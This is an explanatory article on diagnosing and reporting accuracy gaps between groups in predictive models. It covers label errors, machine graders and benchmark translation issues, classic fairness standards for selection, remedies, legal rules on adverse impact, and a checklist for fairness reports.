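To check the labels, the evaluator can draw a random sample from each group and have experts label it again. The experts shouldn't know the original labels or the model's predictions, and preferably not the person's group either. The sample has to be fairly large. If the experts find 6 wrong labels among 100 people from group B, the 95% interval for the label error rate runs from about 3% to 12%, which is too wide to tell whether wrong labels explain the accuracy gap.

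Relabelling only the cases where the model's prediction differs from the label costs less, but it misses errors that the model shares with the labels, and every correction raises the model's measured accuracy. If the model reproduced faulty records exactly, no cases would be relabelled.

Automated checks for label errors have a similar weakness. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took a set of face photographs and shrank the outlines in a share of the women's images, leaving the men's unchanged. They then trained models on some of the images and counted where the models confidently disagreed with the labels on the rest. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3% with no faulty outlines to 15% when half were faulty. When all of them were faulty, the warning signs weakened because the models had learned the fault. Disagreement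 can also mean that the model is wrong or that a group's images are harder.

The same experiment shows how badly faulty labels can distort the measured gap between groups. The researchers measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the labels. As the share of faulty outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

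Another check is to compare how often raters agree in each group. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests language models on riddles from many cultures, two human raters agreed perfectly about answers to Luganda riddles but much less about Ukrainian ones, where kappa was 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

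Kappa depends on the base rate, meaning how often the raters accept an answer. Two raters who agree on 90% of answers have a kappa of 0.80 if each accepts half the answers, but only 0.44 if each accepts a tenth. A low kappa may therefore reflect a very high or low base rate rather than careless rating. Raters can also make the same mistakes, so a high kappa doesn't show that their labels are correct.

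### Expert and machine labels on medical scans

Expert labels are expensive, so many datasets of medical scans use outlines drawn by software. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested a model that outlines breast tumours, using the Dice score, which measures overlap with a reference outline from 0 to 1. The gap in score between the youngest and oldest patients was 0.056 against the software's outlines and 0.040 against radiologists' outlines, each with a standard error of about 0.016. The study doesn't test whether the two gaps differ, although using the same patients for both makes that comparison more precise. A model trained on the software's outlines had a gap of 0.066 against the radiologists' outlines, so errors in the software's outlines probably affected the model as well as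 the measurement.

In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one model's predictions on 76 neck scans against both expert labels and machine labels. None of the 63 comparisons between groups was significant with the expert labels. With the machine labels, 11 were significant, all of them between age groups, even though the age gap was smaller, at 0.6 Dice points (hundredths) instead of 2.7. They explain that the machine labels came from a model trained on some of the same data, so the two models agreed closely and the scores varied much less.

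That explanation seems incomplete. The gap shrank about as much as the spread of the scores did, so it was no larger relative to the noise. The reversal is also less dramatic than it sounds, because before the correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for the main age comparison were about 3% with expert labels and 0.3% with machine labels. They are still right that anyone who reports a gap should state where the labels came from and how large the gap is.

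### Translated questions and machine graders

In benchmarks for language models, faulty questions or grading may cause an accuracy gap between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, re-examined MGSM, the translated mathematics benchmark. GPT5 had scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The grading software had misread French numbers, in which 2.000 means two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score rose by 2 points, so the gap fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

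This is strong evidence that most of the gap was spurious, but the true gap may be larger than 1.2 points. Peter and colleagues mainly looked for errors in questions that most strong models got wrong, and they kept revising those questions until models could answer them. They also had a language model do the retranslation, which can make questions easier. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in human and machine translations. On a reading test, the gap with English was 4.7 points with human translations and 1.1 with machine translations. On a test of logical inference, it was 10.0 and 4.1.

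Language models also grade free-text answers, and they may grade some groups more harshly. The share of answers that a grader accepts is

share accepted = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in two languages, and the grader's specificity is 70% in both. If its sensitivity is 90% in the first language and 80% in the second, it will accept 78% and 70% of the answers, an 8-point gap that the grader alone has created.

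*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to undo this by estimating both rates from a sample that people have graded:

true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the right rates for each language, this gives 80% in both. But if the evaluator uses the average sensitivity of 85% for both, the corrected accuracies are 87% and 73%, and the false gap grows to almost 15 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which is about comparing models, likewise warns against using the same correction for both models without evidence that the grader is equally good on each.

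Language-model graders seem to differ from human raters more for some languages than for others. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared three language-model graders with three human raters. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did, but their scores averaged about 0.3 points below the human scores for languages with more available data and matched them for languages with little. Machine grading would therefore make a gap favouring the better-resourced languages look smaller.

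A matched-pair test isolates the grader's effect by changing only how an answer is written. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) used 40 correct science answers, each written in both standard English and the English of a second-language speaker. One small model rejected the second-language version of two answers but accepted the standard version of both. Two rejections could easily be chance, but the model was also less confident in the second-language version of 95% of the answers.

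*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups and found no significant difference in error rates in any of 21 tests after correction. This doesn't show that the error rates are equal, because in one dataset the model disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and with 23% to 30% of other groups' labels.

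All these corrections assume that the human grades are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to allow for human mistakes if their rates are known and they are independent of the grader's mistakes. If people and the grader both mark down answers in second-language English, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the correction will leave the bias in place.

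## Deciding whether a diagnosed gap is unfair and what to do about it

Knowing why a model is less accurate for one group doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair. In case 2, where group B was scarce in the training data, the course model misses 36 of the group's 80 completers. It would miss 24 if its sensitivity were the same as for group A. If a college uses the model to award places, 12 people lose a place because nobody collected enough data on people like them. The developer didn't intend this but could have prevented it.

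A gap due to base rates may be harmless, as when a disease is more common in old age. It may also reflect earlier injustice. For example, fewer people in one group may complete a college course because their schools never taught them the necessary mathematics. The low base rate and the resulting low scores are correct, but a college that turns these people away adds to their disadvantage. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who wrote in 1961 that a test comparing groups can directly answer only one question: "How do these groups differ under existing cultural conditions?"

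*Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) makes a similar point about individuals. If a badly taught student fails a test, we can conclude that the student doesn't know the material, but not that the student lacks talent or motivation. Camilli also warns that a technically sound test can do substantial harm when people use it for something it wasn't designed for.

### Rival definitions of fair selection

Around 1970, researchers in testing proposed several standards for judging whether a selection procedure is fair. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole compares the main ones and adds her own.

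Under Cleary's standard, predictions must not be consistently too high or too low for any group. If one regression line doesn't fit everyone, the college uses a separate line for each group and selects the people with the highest predictions. Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed a similar standard in 1971, in which the lowest-scoring person selected from each group must have the same chance of success. Robert Thorndike argued in the same year that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. Under Cole's standard, people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Robert Linn described a standard of equal precision in 1973 but did not advocate it.

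The table applies these standards to case 1, where group B has more completers, and treats the people flagged as the people selected. The last column gives the number of people the college would have to select from group B to meet each standard, if it kept selecting 1,800 people from group A. (The first row and the last column assume the same bell curves as before.)

| Standard | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | People to select from B |
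|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary, Einhorn and Bass | Chance of completing at the lowest score selected | 46% | 69% | 162 |
| Thorndike | Number selected ÷ number who would complete | 1,800/2,000 (90%) | 124/160 (77.5%) | 144 |
| Cole | Share of would-be completers selected | 70% | 70% | 124 |
| Linn | Share of those selected who complete | 78% | 90% | 182 |

Case 1 meets Cole's standard but fails Thorndike's by 12.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 21 points. If the college selected 144 people from group B to meet Thorndike's standard, it would select 78% of that group's completers and so fail Cole's.

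Richard Darlington instead asked the institution to state how much it values selecting members of a particular group. If it would accept performance k points lower from them, it adds k to their predicted performance and then selects the people with the highest totals. Setting k to zero gives Cleary's standard.

Cole works through an example in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. One regression line fits both groups, but the minority's average test score is a standard deviation lower, and 31% of minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. The college would select about 4 minority applicants under Cleary's standard, 13 under Thorndike's, 16 under Cole's, and 20 under Darlington's if k were half a standard deviation of performance. Under Cleary's standard, minority applicants who would succeed have about a 10% chance of a place,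 compared with 37% for majority applicants who would succeed. About 75 of the 100 people selected would succeed under Cole's standard, compared with 76 under Cleary's. In the example where switching to Cole's standard lowers the success rate most, it falls from 88% to 81%.

In case 1 the order is reversed, and Cleary's standard gives group B more places than Cole's does. Group B has the higher base rate in this case, while the minority group Cole considers has the lower one. None of these standards always favours minorities.

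Darlington also showed when the standards conflict by restating them as correlations. Suppose the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score. Cleary's standard then requires test scores to have a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 with group membership. Thorndike's requires 0.2, and a standard closely related to Cole's requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The three figures agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. When the test predicts less well, Cleary's standard permits larger group differences in scores and Cole's permits smaller ones.

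### Petersen and Novick's criticism

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found an inconsistency in the standards of Thorndike, Cole and Linn. Each standard concerns people who are selected or would succeed, but applying the same reasoning to people who are rejected or would fail often gives a different answer.

Thorndike's standard gives group B 144 places in case 1, but 154 if the college applies it to rejections instead. The college rejects 8,200 people from group A, where 8,000 would fail to complete, so the ratio of rejections to failures is 1.025. The same ratio in group B means rejecting 246 people and selecting the other 154. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, both versions of the standard can hold only if the base rates are equal or the college selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed.

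The conflict can be much larger. In case 2, selecting 70% of group B's completers, as in group A, means selecting about 104 people from group B. Matching group A's 95% rejection rate for non-completers means selecting about 53. Someone who cares about fairness to capable applicants would therefore choose a very different threshold from someone who cares about keeping out unsuitable ones, even though both are matching a rate to group A's.

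Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick were wrong about one part of their case, the claim that sensitivity and specificity can both be equal across groups only if base rates are equal too. In Case 1, both are equal even though the base rates differ.

Statistical convenience doesn't settle the choice between standards either. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people for the US aviation authority and randomly labelled 100 people in each as the minority, so the selection procedure was fair by construction. Even so, the rates that Cole's and Linn's standards each require to be equal were up to 1.2 times as high in the larger group as in the smaller one. Thorndike's standard performed about as well as the other two, and Lewis concluded that the choice has to depend on what the testing agency means by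 fairness.

### What people think fairness requires

Those who want equal error rates start with the people whom mistakes harm. Cole argues that if a test predicts poorly for a group, the institution should select more people from that group, not fewer, because it chose the test and can look for a better one. Camilli cites a study of American law schools, which found that 72% to 88% of the minority students whom a rule based only on test scores and grades would have rejected went on to pass the bar exam. (Those students had got in on other grounds, so they may have been unusually promising.)

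But a developer can equalise error rates by making the model worse, as Corbett-Davies and Goel's experiment showed. In case 2, lowering group A's sensitivity to 55% and its specificity to 92.5% would remove the gap. The model would miss 300 more completers in group A and select 200 more people who won't finish, and nobody in group B would be better off. Even if the developer doesn't make the model worse, equal error rates usually require the college to treat people with the same chance of completing differently because of their group.

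Others want the best available prediction for each person and the same cut-off for everyone. Robert Guion took this view in 1966, defining unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. Camilli notes that selecting people by the best predictions also maximises the average performance of those selected.

But predictions can satisfy this standard while being useless for one group. If a model in case 2 gave everyone in group B the base rate as a score, it would be calibrated, but the college would select nobody from the group, not even the 80 people who would have completed the course. Cole gives a less extreme example in which none of 100 minority applicants are selected under Cleary's standard, although 16% of them would succeed. An institution that cares only about this standard has no reason to pay for better data on the group.

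A third position judges a procedure by the consequences of its decisions. Petersen and Novick recommended assigning a value to each of the four possible outcomes and selecting whoever improves the expected total. If b is the benefit of selecting someone who will succeed instead of rejecting them, and c is the harm of selecting someone who will fail instead of rejecting them, the college should select anyone whose chance of success is above

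c / (b + c)

The threshold for admission is a 50% chance of graduating if rejecting a capable student is as bad as admitting one who drops out, and 25% if it is three times as bad.

Under this approach, the same gap can matter in one use and not in another. In case 3, where the scores for group B are too low, the model overlooks 59 of the 80 completers. If the college uses the model to award places, those 59 people suffer a serious loss. If it uses the model to offer extra tutoring to everyone who isn't flagged, those 59 people get tutoring they don't need, and only one person who needs help goes without.

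The values are hard to agree on. Camilli thinks making them explicit is clearly desirable but doubts that people will reach a consensus. A college, an applicant and a taxpayer may each assign a different value to a failed year of study, and whoever sets the values can justify almost any threshold. Cole has a related worry about Darlington's k. An institution eager to select more people from a group may give too little thought to how many of them will fail, although failing harms them too.

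How people will use the score can guide the choice of fairness standard. If a doctor reads it as a probability, calibration errors do direct harm, so calibration should come first. If a college uses it to allocate places, the share of capable applicants in each group who are rejected matters more. The evaluator should agree on the standard with the people responsible for the decision before seeing the results, because almost any model will pass one of these standards and fail another.

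### From finding to remedy

The remedy depends on the cause, so the diagnosis matters even to people who disagree about fairness. The table starts with whether there are enough test cases and whether the labels are correct, because the other findings depend on both.

| Finding | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The interval contains both zero and a gap large enough to matter | Collect more test cases from the group | The model itself stays the same |
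| The records are wrong more often for one group | Relabel, starting with the test data | Mistakes that the experts share with the original records |
| The group's error keeps falling as its training cases increase | Collect more training cases | Irreducible error |
| The group's learning curve has levelled off at a high error | Add more informative inputs, or try another type of model | Outcomes that no available input predicts |
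| The model ranks the group's members well but scores them too high or too low | Recalibrate the scores | Poor ranking |
| One question or input works differently for the group | Change or remove it | A disadvantage shared by all the questions |
| The gap disappears at the same base rate or case mix | Reconsider the threshold and look into why the groups differ | Whatever caused the difference |
| No repair works well enough, and mistakes do serious harm | Restrict the use of the model | The mistakes of whatever replaces it |

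In case 1 the gap disappears at a shared base rate, so collecting training data is not the priority. But the college should test more people from group B to confirm that sensitivity is equal. The scores are also too low for group B, which matters if staff read them as probabilities. Recalibrating would correct this, but with the same threshold the college would then select 84% of group B's completers and 70% of group A's. It therefore has to decide whether it cares more about accurate scores or equal sensitivity.

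In case 2 the developer should first draw a learning curve for group B, to see whether to pay for more training cases or for new inputs. Meanwhile the college could lower the threshold for group B until the model selects 70% of that group's completers. That would give places to 12 more people who will finish, but it would also double wrong selections from 24 to 48. Whether this is worthwhile depends on b and c.

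In case 3, recalibration would fix most of the problem. The model would select about 71 people from group B instead of 22, including 54 of the 80 completers instead of 21. But this correction uses group membership, which can be illegal. In 1981 the US Employment Service began to give job applicants a percentile rank within their own ethnic group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice. A developer who recalibrates an American hiring tool separately for each race may therefore be breaking the law. If the low scores in case 3 come from counting logins to the course website, the developer could instead replace the login count with a measure of study that works for both groups, which would fix the cause and apply the same rule to everyone.

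### What to do while the evidence is inconclusive

After a test on 100 people from group B, the gap in accuracy could be anywhere from −2 to 12 points. If the college assesses 400 people from the group each year, waiting for better evidence means choosing to accept that the model might make anywhere from 8 fewer to 48 more mistakes about them each year than it would at group A's accuracy.

How acceptable a gap is depends on whether anyone can undo the model's mistakes. A college that uses the model to offer tutoring can keep using it while collecting more test cases, because teachers will soon notice a struggling student whom the model overlooked. If the model awards places, rejected applicants may never get another chance. In that case, it would be safer for staff to make the decisions for both groups and record the model's predictions without acting on them. This would still add test cases,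 but only from admitted applicants, so the college might also admit a few applicants at random.

Restricting the model isn't always the cautious choice, because whatever replaces it may be more biased. During the debates over testing in the 1960s and 1970s, defenders of tests had this worry about interviews. The evaluator should also measure the alternative's errors in each group, if there are enough records to do so.

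*Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors* (Aguinis and Smith, 2007) shows how to estimate the harm if a check with low power misses a test's bias. The share of a group selected or rejected by mistake is the share whose scores lie between the cut-off in use and the correct one for that group. In the earlier example of an entrance test, a college wanted an expected mark of 60 and used a cut-off of 50, but people in group B needed a score of 60 to reach that expected mark because their line had a lower intercept. If group B's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, a quarter of the group lies between 50 and 60. The college would admit all of them, although their expected marks are below 60. Expected marks are averages for people with the same score, so some individuals will do better than expected and others worse. An evaluator can repeat the calculation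 with the largest difference between the groups' lines that the data don't rule out.

Developers should also decide in advance how many more cases to collect, when to repeat the test, and which results would justify lifting or extending the restriction. Otherwise a temporary restriction can last for years. Testing after each new batch and stopping at the first significant result would also raise the false alarm rate well above 5%.

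### How the law treats small samples

Current law gives little exact guidance. In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, and federal personnel rules dropped the guidelines from July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect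 in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, points out that the agency's agenda does not itself change the law, and DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact. New York City requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools, in which each group's selection rate is compared with the highest one, but it sets no pass mark and requires no significance test. Auditors may exclude from the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned, but it specifies no sample size or significance level. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone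 these duties, so developers should check when they apply.

The four-fifths rule is a poor test for an accuracy gap. Case 2 passes it easily, because the model selects 17% of group B and 18% of group A, even though group B's completers are much less likely to get a place. Case 1 fails it, with group A as the disadvantaged group. The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. If two groups both have a true selection rate of 18%, a sample of 100 people from one of them will have a selection rate below four-fifths of that about 18% of the time. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is currently no empirical evidence that 0.8 represents unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9.

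### What to report

Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in hiring tools and found that 75% of results came without any estimate of their variability. Leaving this out can hide most of the risk. If the expected ratio between two groups' selection rates is 0.85, the chance that the true ratio is below 0.8 may be small or substantial, depending on how uncertain the estimate is. They propose a standard report card that covers the severity of possible harm and the uncertainty about it, and they recommend stating how strong the underlying knowledge is. Nobody has yet tested whether the card helps readers.

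A report on an accuracy gap should contain:

- the version of the model, the decision it supports, and what happens to people when it is wrong
- how the evaluator chose the groups, whether before or after seeing the results, and how they determined who belongs to each
- the number of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group, from which readers can calculate any of the standards above
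- an interval for every gap, the minimum detectable gap, and the margin fixed in advance
- the gap before and after adjusting for base rates and case mix, with the variables held fixed
- calibration results and learning curves for each group, or the reason they are missing
- what the recorded outcome leaves out, whose outcomes are unknown, and the results of any relabelling
- the causes that the evidence supports and those it can't rule out
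- the fairness standard applied, who chose it and why, and the result under at least one rival standard
- the remedy, the person responsible for it, and the date of the next test
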